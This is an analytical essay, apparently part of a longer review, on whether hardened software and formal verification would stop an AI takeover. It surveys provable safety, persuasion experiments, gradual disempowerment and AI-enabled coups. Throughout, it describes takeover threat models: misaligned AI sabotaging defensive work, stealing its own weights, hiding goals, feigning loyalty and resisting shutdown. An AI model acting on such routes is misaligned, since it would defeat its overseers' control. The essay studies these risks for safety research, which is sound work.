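Even if an AI would attack computers, secure software is a solution only if it can withstand an attacker more intelligent than the people who wrote it. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argues that mathematical proof makes this possible. An AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. In a 2023 talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be impossible.

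Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proofs being easy to check, even though finding them can be extremely hard. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol can take two values, there are about a trillion strings of 40 symbols (2⁴⁰). If someone can divide the problem into two parts that each need 20 symbols, only about two million strings are left to search (2²⁰ + 2²⁰). They expect AI to become good at finding proofs partly because it can learn to divide problems in this way.

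A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules. A 300-line program can do this for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, in time proportional to the proof's length. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compared checking a proof to recognising a needle after someone else has searched the haystack.

People can rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. If a misaligned AI wrote a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and the proof checker accepted the proof, the AI's motives wouldn't matter. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

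Proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a formal proof that it follows specified safety rules. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to physical machines. Secure hardware inside a drone or a laboratory machine would check that an action complies with a formal rule before the machine could carry it out. They call this a provable contract.

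Their main example is a terrorist plot taken from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with AI-controlled drones and publicise the attack with AI accounts on social media. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a check at every stage:

- AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that it could prove safe for humans.
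- DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.
- Drones would not fly without one either.
- Social media accounts would have to prove that a human was behind them.
- Data centre chips would run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and chip factories would sell only chips that enforced this.

The plot fails if any one of the essential checks holds, so the defensive plan doesn't depend on a single barrier. But few of the terrorists' steps are break-ins. They pay for the laboratory's services and fly their own drones, so the checks would have to limit what machines do for their rightful owners, which goes much further than keeping intruders out. Secure software is still necessary, because without it an attacker could disable the checks.

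Some of the rules are also much harder to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, though such a rule would not keep out someone with a stolen password. It is much harder to specify that a biological design is safe for humans, since that requires a formal account of what the design would do inside a human body.

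They would start by protecting nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They don't want a few trusted people to control these, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail those people. As an example of how badly people have protected even the most dangerous systems, they cite a report that the code guarding US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

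Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is probably the only way to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. They cite a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that any statement true in every possible model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI might find. This reasoning applies to a mathematical description of the computer, but a real machine can behave in ways the description leaves out, for example when someone tampers with its chips. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that hardware also needs proofs of safety, and propose sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys.

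Later proposals aim for less than a guarantee. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine AI rapidly replacing today's flawed code with formally verified versions. Each replacement would enlarge what they call the "formally safe zone" and make a takeover harder, so the work would have some value long before it was complete. They suggest having plans ready, because governments may suddenly want secure infrastructure after a serious AI-powered attack. Omohundro has also linked proofs to the worry about stolen hardware. Chips with provable protections would let people put hard limits on how much computing power an AI used and whether it could copy itself.

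*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to the actions of AI agents. An agent would have to attach a short certificate to some or all of its proposed actions, proving that they satisfy an agreed rule, but its developers could otherwise build it however they liked. Verification is also part of more conventional security planning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks it ninth in importance and says it can secure substantial parts of a system without eliminating all risks.

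### Buterin's case for the defender

Dai gave up on security partly because attackers seemed to have a permanent advantage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects that advantage to disappear. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks people with access to such technology would also have much better protection.

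Buterin begins with the biological weapons that kill almost everyone in the race ending. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, devices that tell people immediately when they are infected by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, which together makes a factor of 18. Buterin claims that the attack might partly fail, and that a high chance of failure could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war against an AI.

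These defences would work only under three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not secretly control all of them. The AI must also be unable to hack and disable every country's or city's defences at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin thinks local control could go either way, depending on choices governments make over the next few years. He devotes most of his effort to defences against hacking and persuasion, which he says pessimists tend to treat as lost causes.

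Secure software bears mainly on the condition about hacking. Buterin concedes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent tool for finding bugs, the attacker will find a lot of them. But if such tools are openly available, a software company could run them automatically every time its programmers change the code, and fix the flaws before release. Attackers would see the program only after those flaws were gone. Buterin therefore expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to strongly favour defenders, even though the period before it may favour attackers. The argument requires defenders' tools to be good enough to find the same bugs, but it doesn't require defenders to be more intelligent than attackers.

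He supports this with a graph of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code. The figures come from a survey that GPT Deep Research, an AI research tool, compiled for him, and they assume that programmers use the best security techniques. The graph is weak evidence about software in general, because most software is written less carefully. A falling rate also doesn't guarantee fewer bugs in total. At the pace of code growth that the NCSC cites, the rate would have to halve every 3.5 years to keep the total constant.

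His observation that engineers have become better at sandboxing is more persuasive. Sandboxing means running a program in isolation so that a flaw in it does little damage elsewhere, which reduces the amount of code that has to be perfect.

Buterin expects two kinds of bug to persist. Some will arise because human intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what people want the program to do. Others will remain in software that isn't critical to security, because companies will prefer to use better tools to add features or save money. He argues that neither kind would matter when an attacker tries to take control of "the thing keeping us alive", because the security goal is simple and the incentive to meet it is enormous.

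That depends on keeping critical and uncritical software apart. A city might run flawless software on its virus sensors but connect them to an office computer full of bugs. If the office computer has permission to switch the sensors off, an intruder can do so through that computer without finding a flaw in the sensors.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity. He replies to them that AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and that if these copies couldn't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This argument works only if some of that intelligence is on the defenders' side, but Kokotajlo (2025) pointed out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns to make AI loyal to people.

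Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants defensive technology to spread widely and worries about plans to build a single dominant AI and rely on its being aligned. He still favours slowing the development of superintelligence, because delay would give defenders more time. He also thinks hardware needs much higher security standards. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports on a later essay in which he argues for AI-assisted formal verification.

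Recent work on the Firefox browser gives Buterin's forecast some support. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer as saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can make fixes and get them to users quickly. This condition would not apply in Buterin's endgame, because developers would find the bugs before release, whereas the Firefox bugs were found in a browser that people were already using.

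### A question that assumes security is solved

In 2022 a computer scientist from outside AI suggested on LessWrong that software specialists could help prevent hacking, which seemed to be one of the main ways a new AI would gain power. The writer found it unsettling that work outside AI safety might turn out to be futile, and asked readers to set aside whether preventing hacking was feasible. Engineers had already built a few systems with very strong guarantees, such as seL4, a small operating system core with a machine-checked proof.

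The questioner asked how much the risk from AI would fall if engineers eliminated almost all vulnerabilities in important applications and people upgraded the great majority of old software, including the programs inside everyday devices, to the same standard. The questioner noted that the proofs behind existing systems don't cover attacks on the hardware itself, but asked readers to assume that engineers had solved those problems too. Under these assumptions, an AI could still deceive an employee or use access that its owner had given it. One reader answered that security could only provide time for something else to solve the problem.

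## The view that secure software would only delay a capable AI

The view that security can only delay a capable AI rests mainly on substitution, which means that an attacker switches to another route when one closes. If an AI can't break into a cloud company's servers, it might earn money and rent them, or talk an employee into giving it access. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists hacking as only one of the "cognitive superpowers" he borrows from Nick Bostrom. The others include designing better AI, manipulating people and quickly generating wealth.

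Even the upgrade imagined in the LessWrong question would leave some old software in place, so an attacker could also switch to targets that still run it. An AI looking for computing power could skip the best-defended data centres and try a neglected university cluster. Hardening 90% of machines might therefore prevent far fewer than 90% of break-ins.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

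Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this argument furthest. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that outside chess, too, it becomes easier to foresee that an AI will reach its goal as the AI gets smarter, even though its actions become harder to foresee.

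Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would use technology that people didn't know was possible, as when the Aztecs first faced guns. They admit that they don't know what angle it would take and call that "a hard call". If they are right, closing off known routes would help only until the AI found an unfamiliar one. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI 2027 in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, writing that whatever method a superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan that people can think of.

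The chess analogy leaves out that both players start with equal pieces. A weak player who would lose every ordinary game to a strong program can often win if the program starts without its queen. Hardening software similarly takes away some of what an AI could use.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) makes the related objection that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that each step gives people a chance to intervene. Sable might struggle to steal its weights if AI companies tightened their security, or to start a pandemic if laboratories did the same. Cheap language models could also continuously check an AI's memory, emails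 and other output for signs of scheming.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Sable would have found another way. But they could say the same about any proposed defence, so this reply can't help anyone decide which defences are worth building. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, argues that the details matter because even slightly different takeover stories suggest substantially different research and policies.

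The strength of the reply also depends on how capable the AI is. It is plausible for an AI that outmatches humanity as thoroughly as Stockfish outmatches an amateur chess player. An AI only slightly better than the best human experts would have fewer ideas that nobody had anticipated, and Kraus doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs powerful enough to be a point of no return. If AI improves gradually, the available systems could be dangerous for a long time while still having few alternatives to hacking.

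### Who would build the defences

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end because they will have very capable AI too. The discussion under Kokotajlo's post centered on whether that AI would be on the defenders' side.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the most capable systems are misaligned and allied with one another. Demski pointed out that these systems would also develop the defensive technology. They could fail to produce a defence that would block a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. For example, if a government asked such an AI to replace the software that runs its power grid, the AI could do excellent work on most of it and leave a flaw in the few controllers it wanted to use later.

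Kokotajlo thought the AI could do this without arousing suspicion by putting money and publicity into many defensive projects, but not into those that would stop it. He compared this to how AI companies behave today. He argued that a company that truly cared about preventing a concentration of power would put resources into better ways of governing itself and lobby to make them compulsory. Companies can neglect this without looking sinister because people don't agree on what a responsible company should do, just as they wouldn't agree on which defences a trustworthy AI should build.

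Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied that people could check whether the AI was holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list of 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it not to. Davidson doubted that the company would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much it would help, but he was more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

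Davidson's test can only catch omissions that human experts can notice. If the defence that matters is one no human would think of, it will be missing from both lists. An AI could also propose the right project and then do it badly. Formal verification might catch that, but Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that a superintelligence would design even mathematically verifiable tools to exploit bugs in the proof checker, or to mislead people about what the tools did. A short proof checker leaves little room for bugs, but misunderstanding is harder to rule out, because a person still has to judge the specification.

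Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, questioned the comparison with AI companies. A few nonprofits can't make a company change course, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and Finnveden thought OpenBrain's staff would have that much influence over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company in which everyone wanted strong defences and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one in which the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees didn't. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the company's leaders already distrust the AI.

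They also disagreed about how far trustworthy AI could safely lag behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, because the leader could think of a strategy its rival had missed or sabotage the rival's work. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

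Davidson answered that a six-month gap seemed fine, because it would take many years to roll out large-scale physical infrastructure and carry out a takeover. The second-best company could still supply air filters, sensors and secure control systems before the leading AI was ready to act. He saw this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project. His reply is much stronger if construction takes as long as it does today than in AI 2027, where robot factories expand very quickly.

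Having several rival AIs might not help if they were all misaligned. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since a single defector could expose all the others. People could also use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas AIs planning a coup would be breaking the law and lying. Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals for siding with people, but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Demski was more pessimistic about rivalry because even thousands of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might turn out alike.

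Kokotajlo also gave an example of an AI substituting military force for hacking. Even if France's power grid could withstand hacking by a superintelligence, he argued, France would still have to defeat the AI's enormous army of robots and drones, built in the United States and China. He agreed that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike and that a real conflict might be messier than the one in his scenario, but he didn't think the defences would change who won.

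Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion, doubted that defenders would prepare in time even without sabotage. As an example, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some had developed during long conversations with chatbots. This is only one example, and the Firefox repairs are evidence against his view.

Buterin's point that a real superintelligence should be able to write secure code still limits the substitution argument. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could succeed by almost any route can't also believe that it couldn't write secure code. To remain pessimistic about security, they have to argue that the AIs able to write such code won't do so honestly.

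### Persuasion as another way in

If software became very difficult to break into, an AI could instead try to persuade the people who control the software. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that such an AI often wouldn't need to lie. It could emphasize some evidence and ignore the rest, which is harder to catch than a false statement. The writer offers this as an impression and doesn't defend it strongly, but experiments have since tested how persuasive AI is.

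*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with people, involving 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which. They then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

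| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

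The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

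*How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an earlier study that pointed to the same mechanism. AISI and several universities tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people and found that factual detail mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. Current systems therefore seem to persuade in a familiar way, by supplying factual detail, but do it very fast. The results give little support to the idea that an AI could make an argument nobody could resist.

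The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI would probably have to keep talking to people to maintain their political support, but it would need to succeed only once to get a password.

Actions are therefore a better guide to this danger than opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Giving away a few pence is also much easier than breaking an employer's security rules.

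*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the kind of deception an intruder would use. It studied scams in which a criminal builds a friendship or romance online before asking for something. For seven days, participants exchanged messages with both an AI and a human operator, without knowing one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. Only about 22 people took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

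In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied manipulation, meaning persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a particular investment. The researchers told some copies to use manipulative tactics and others not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read information cards instead of talking to the model.

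In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the copies told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other copies. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. The model had its strongest effect on financial decisions and its weakest on health, and results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. An AI that can persuade people to invest therefore can't necessarily persuade them to do everything else.

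*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with a short video of a human advocate in an experiment with 12,988 people. The chatbots' average effect on opinions about immigration was about one and a half times the video's. Some of that difference may come from the conversation format, because the person in the video couldn't answer objections.

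There is much less evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects by now. He finds no sign of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

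One explanation for the lack of visible effects on elections is that persuaders need an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do for a stranger. An AI working inside a company wouldn't have this problem, because engineers would read its messages all day as part of their jobs. It would also need to win over only a few people with the right access. The lack of visible effects on elections is therefore only weak evidence against this route.

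### How much risk substitution would leave

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether an AI has alternatives. Let *f* be the share of takeover risk that depends on a break-in, *e* the share of those cases that hardening blocks, and *s* the share of the blocked cases in which the AI finds another route and succeeds anyway. The share of the total risk that hardening removes is then:

*f* × *e* × (1 − *s*)

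Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that 60 of 100 possible takeovers depend on a break-in (*f* = 0.6) and that hardening blocks 48 of those (*e* = 0.8). If the AI succeeds by another route in half of the 48 (*s* = 0.5), hardening prevents 24 of the 100 takeovers.

| Blocked cases that find another route (*s*) | Takeovers prevented | Takeovers remaining |
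|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 43 | about 57 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 76 |
| 0.9 | about 5 | about 95 |

Perfect security would prevent few additional takeovers if AIs could easily switch routes. Raising *e* from 0.8 to 1 would prevent about 11 more takeovers if *s* were 0.1, but only about one more if *s* were 0.9.

The value of *s* probably rises as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI has more routes to choose from and each is more likely to work. Suppose an AI that can't break in has three other routes, each with a 20% chance of success. If the chances are independent and the AI can try all three, the chance that at least one works is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). If greater ability raises each route's chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to about 88%. But the AI may not get three tries, because a failed attempt could lead people to shut it down. If it gets only one, *s* is no higher than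 the chance of success on its best route.

The value of *s* can differ widely between AIs in ways an average doesn't show. Suppose 30 of the 48 blocked takeovers involve fairly weak systems with *s* = 0.2, and the other 18 involve superintelligent ones with *s* = 0.9. Hardening would prevent 24 takeovers in the first group and about two in the second. Almost all the benefit would come from stopping dangerous but limited AIs, which are also the most likely to need a break-in because people haven't yet given them much power.

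The formula assigns no value to delay, even if hardening held an AI back for a year before it found another route. The value of that year would depend on how people used it. Kraus describes how developers might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, so a year might let them improve a system before it became more dangerous. If they spent the year only on making the AI more capable, they would face the same problem again with a higher *s*.

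An AI that tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails may also leave a record of the attempt. That record could be much stronger evidence of misalignment than the signs that divided OpenBrain's committee, and the developers could then withdraw the AI before it tried anything else. But a cautious AI might foresee this and never make the attempt, so its developers would learn nothing.

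## The view that AI could gain power without breaking in

An AI that already has the access it needs doesn't have to break in, so there is no failed break-in for anyone to discover. In several well-known accounts, people give AI systems money, factories, offices and weapons because the systems do good work, and later find that they can't take these back. The accounts differ on whether any of the AI systems has to want power for this to happen.

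### Targets that drift away from what people want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether he chose well. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on other goals, because it can search a huge number of strategies for hitting a measurable target.

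In the first half of the story, people give AI systems targets that roughly match what they want, such as profit for a company or few complaints for a police force. This works for a while, but then the systems find ways to hit the targets without helping anyone. Companies manipulate their customers, and police forces suppress complaints and hide their failures. People notice some of this, improve the targets and ban the worst tactics. But the economy eventually becomes too complex for people to correct alone, so they use AI for that too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, then resist large reforms.

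People lose control when they hand over correcting the targets. They may not notice, because they are getting richer and the damage looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to delegating all work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get things done, and the workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from changing course.

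Secure code wouldn't prevent this. Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce complaints about its police, and the AI makes the online complaint form so long that most people give up. The city authorised the AI to edit the form, and a formally verified website would still display the long version. Tamper-proof records would stop the AI from deleting complaints, but not from discouraging people from filing them. Christiano does expect companies to turn to theft and extortion eventually, which might involve break-ins, but people could lose control without them.

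### Companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar loss of control caused by competition between companies. At first, software helps managers make decisions. Soon it does most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another because they can agree on deals faster. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

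These companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

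People lose control once they depend on companies that no longer need them. Until then, a government could shut the network down with tolerable harm. In another version of the story, regulators keep up for longer and demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom. Shutting the network down would then mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

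Critch also describes a version that takes less than two years. Automated organisations broker business deals, publish news selected to make them look good, and give people free houses. Drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Even in this version, the organisations gain most of their power through trade.

Every important transaction in these scenarios has a willing buyer and seller, so secure software has no intruder to keep out. Better security could even increase the risk of takeover. If companies currently hesitate to automate because they fear hackers, better security would remove a reason for caution. It would also help protect the automated facilities from people who wanted to shut them down.

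### The economy, culture and the state

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 conference paper. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems.

In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. Until now, a culture that stopped people from working and feeding themselves would have died out, but AI labour would remove that constraint. In politics, states have had reason to look after citizens because they needed citizens' work. A state that runs on AI could be very efficient while giving citizens little say.

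The changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from automation might pay for media that praises it, and voters who believe the media might elect politicians who automate the civil service.

In this account, people lose control gradually, and the decisive step is the loss of their bargaining power. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need workers, and a protest is less threatening to a government whose police are machines. Even an election with flawless voting machines and an accurate count could make little difference if the winners did nothing but approve plans they couldn't understand.

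### An AI that turns against its owners

Some scenarios combine a voluntary handover with a hostile AI. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, training produces some AI systems that want influence for its own sake and perform well because doing so earns them more of it. They have a reason to seem trustworthy if developers favour systems that do.

An automated company might take its owners' money and disappear. A police system might seize resources and resist attempts to switch it off. An automated army might ignore its leaders' orders, and their response might fail because it depends on the same machines. Agent-5 in AI 2027 gains power in much the same way, as people trust it with more and more work.

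An AI authorised to command a government's drones could send them to surround the parliament without anyone hacking the army, because its orders would be valid. The AI would turn against the government at that moment, but Christiano places the loss of control earlier, when society becomes unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. Influence-seeking systems would behave well until that earlier point.

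Christiano expects the final failure to come during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A cyberattack could therefore set off the takeover even if the AI systems that gained power hadn't carried it out. Hardening software and infrastructure would make such an attack less likely, but wouldn't prevent a war or a natural disaster.

### Coups led by people

People could also use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group or even one person might do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts. Such a coup differs from an AI takeover because people choose the goal, but it relies on many of the same kinds of access.

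Dictators today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that obey one person could replace them. The report describes three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Only one of the main mechanisms requires an attack on someone else's computers.

| Mechanism | Does it need cyber offence? |
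|---|---|
| A head of state has military robots built to put his or her orders above the law | No |
| The head of an AI company has its AI build secret loyalties into later systems, which the army then buys | No, though hacking skill could help to hide them |
| A small group uses AI to design and build its own weapons | No |
| A small group hacks robots that the army already uses | Yes |
| A politician uses AI for strategy, propaganda and finding legal loopholes | No |

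A secret loyalty, like the hidden back door in Steinhardt's household robots, is a compromise even if nobody hacks the army. Security inside AI companies could help prevent it, but ordinary protection against outsiders wouldn't be enough, because the person giving the instructions would be in charge of the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend protections that even senior executives can't bypass.

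A coup of this kind could also lead to an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues note that if the leader's AI only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed and the AI might then seize power for itself.

### Would people really lose all their power?

As Bales argues, people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it, because the ability to get things done isn't in fixed supply. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, but other people become healthier and more capable too. For AI to deprive people of nearly all influence, at least some systems would probably need goals so broad that they always sought more resources. An AI that sought to control people would also have to be strong enough to do so, yet still have something to gain from their work or lose from their resistance. Even then, trade might serve it better than force. Bales finds the existing arguments for such claims speculative,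 and guesses that AI won't seek power without limit.

This objection does the most damage to scenarios in which an AI turns on its owners. It is less effective against Critch's scenario, in which companies gain power through trade. Bales accepts that many systems with modest goals could together leave people without what they need, as locusts can strip an area of its plants, but leaves that possibility to other work.

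Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, objects more directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that some people will keep their power if AI remains aligned with its users. People who lose their wages could still own shares and have AI invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Human customers would still decide which culture to pay for. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to coordinate. Davidson therefore expects a dangerous concentration of power among a small elite. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

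He also thinks people could respond as the problem emerged, because a gradual loss of influence would give them time to study it and they could ask AI for help.

One reply to this, from Christiano's interview, is that once AI does almost all the work, people may understand the problem and still be unable to reverse it. Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument also reply that formal authority can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends it. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, however, because English kings lost much of their power in an open struggle that included a civil war, an execution and a deposition.

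Shares and taxes also protect people only while states enforce property rights and collect taxes for their benefit. Customers may not restrain culture much if AI-made culture shapes what they want to buy.

Davidson himself describes how truthful advice might fail to help. In his most plausible version of gradual disempowerment, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Truthful AI is available, but most people prefer systems that play down the danger, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. Some people invest sensibly and keep their influence for a time, but their share of the world's resources shrinks. This version requires AI to be somewhat misaligned without seeking power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay this way, because millions of very capable systems would be working on alignment and would tend either to solve it or to sabotage the work.

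Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios pay too little attention to how people react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one worse, but people have often organised against a technology or changed how they used it. Fear of AI could cause a political upheaval long before the technology was capable of taking control, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. The trend might then split, stop or reverse.

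That makes it less likely that people would lose power gradually without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. In both Christiano's and Critch's stories, people push for reform but fail because they act too late or because other countries carry on. The disagreement is mostly about whether people would recognise the danger while they could still stop. Secure software has little effect on that, except where it keeps records accurate enough for people to see what is happening.

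### Limiting what a trusted AI can seize

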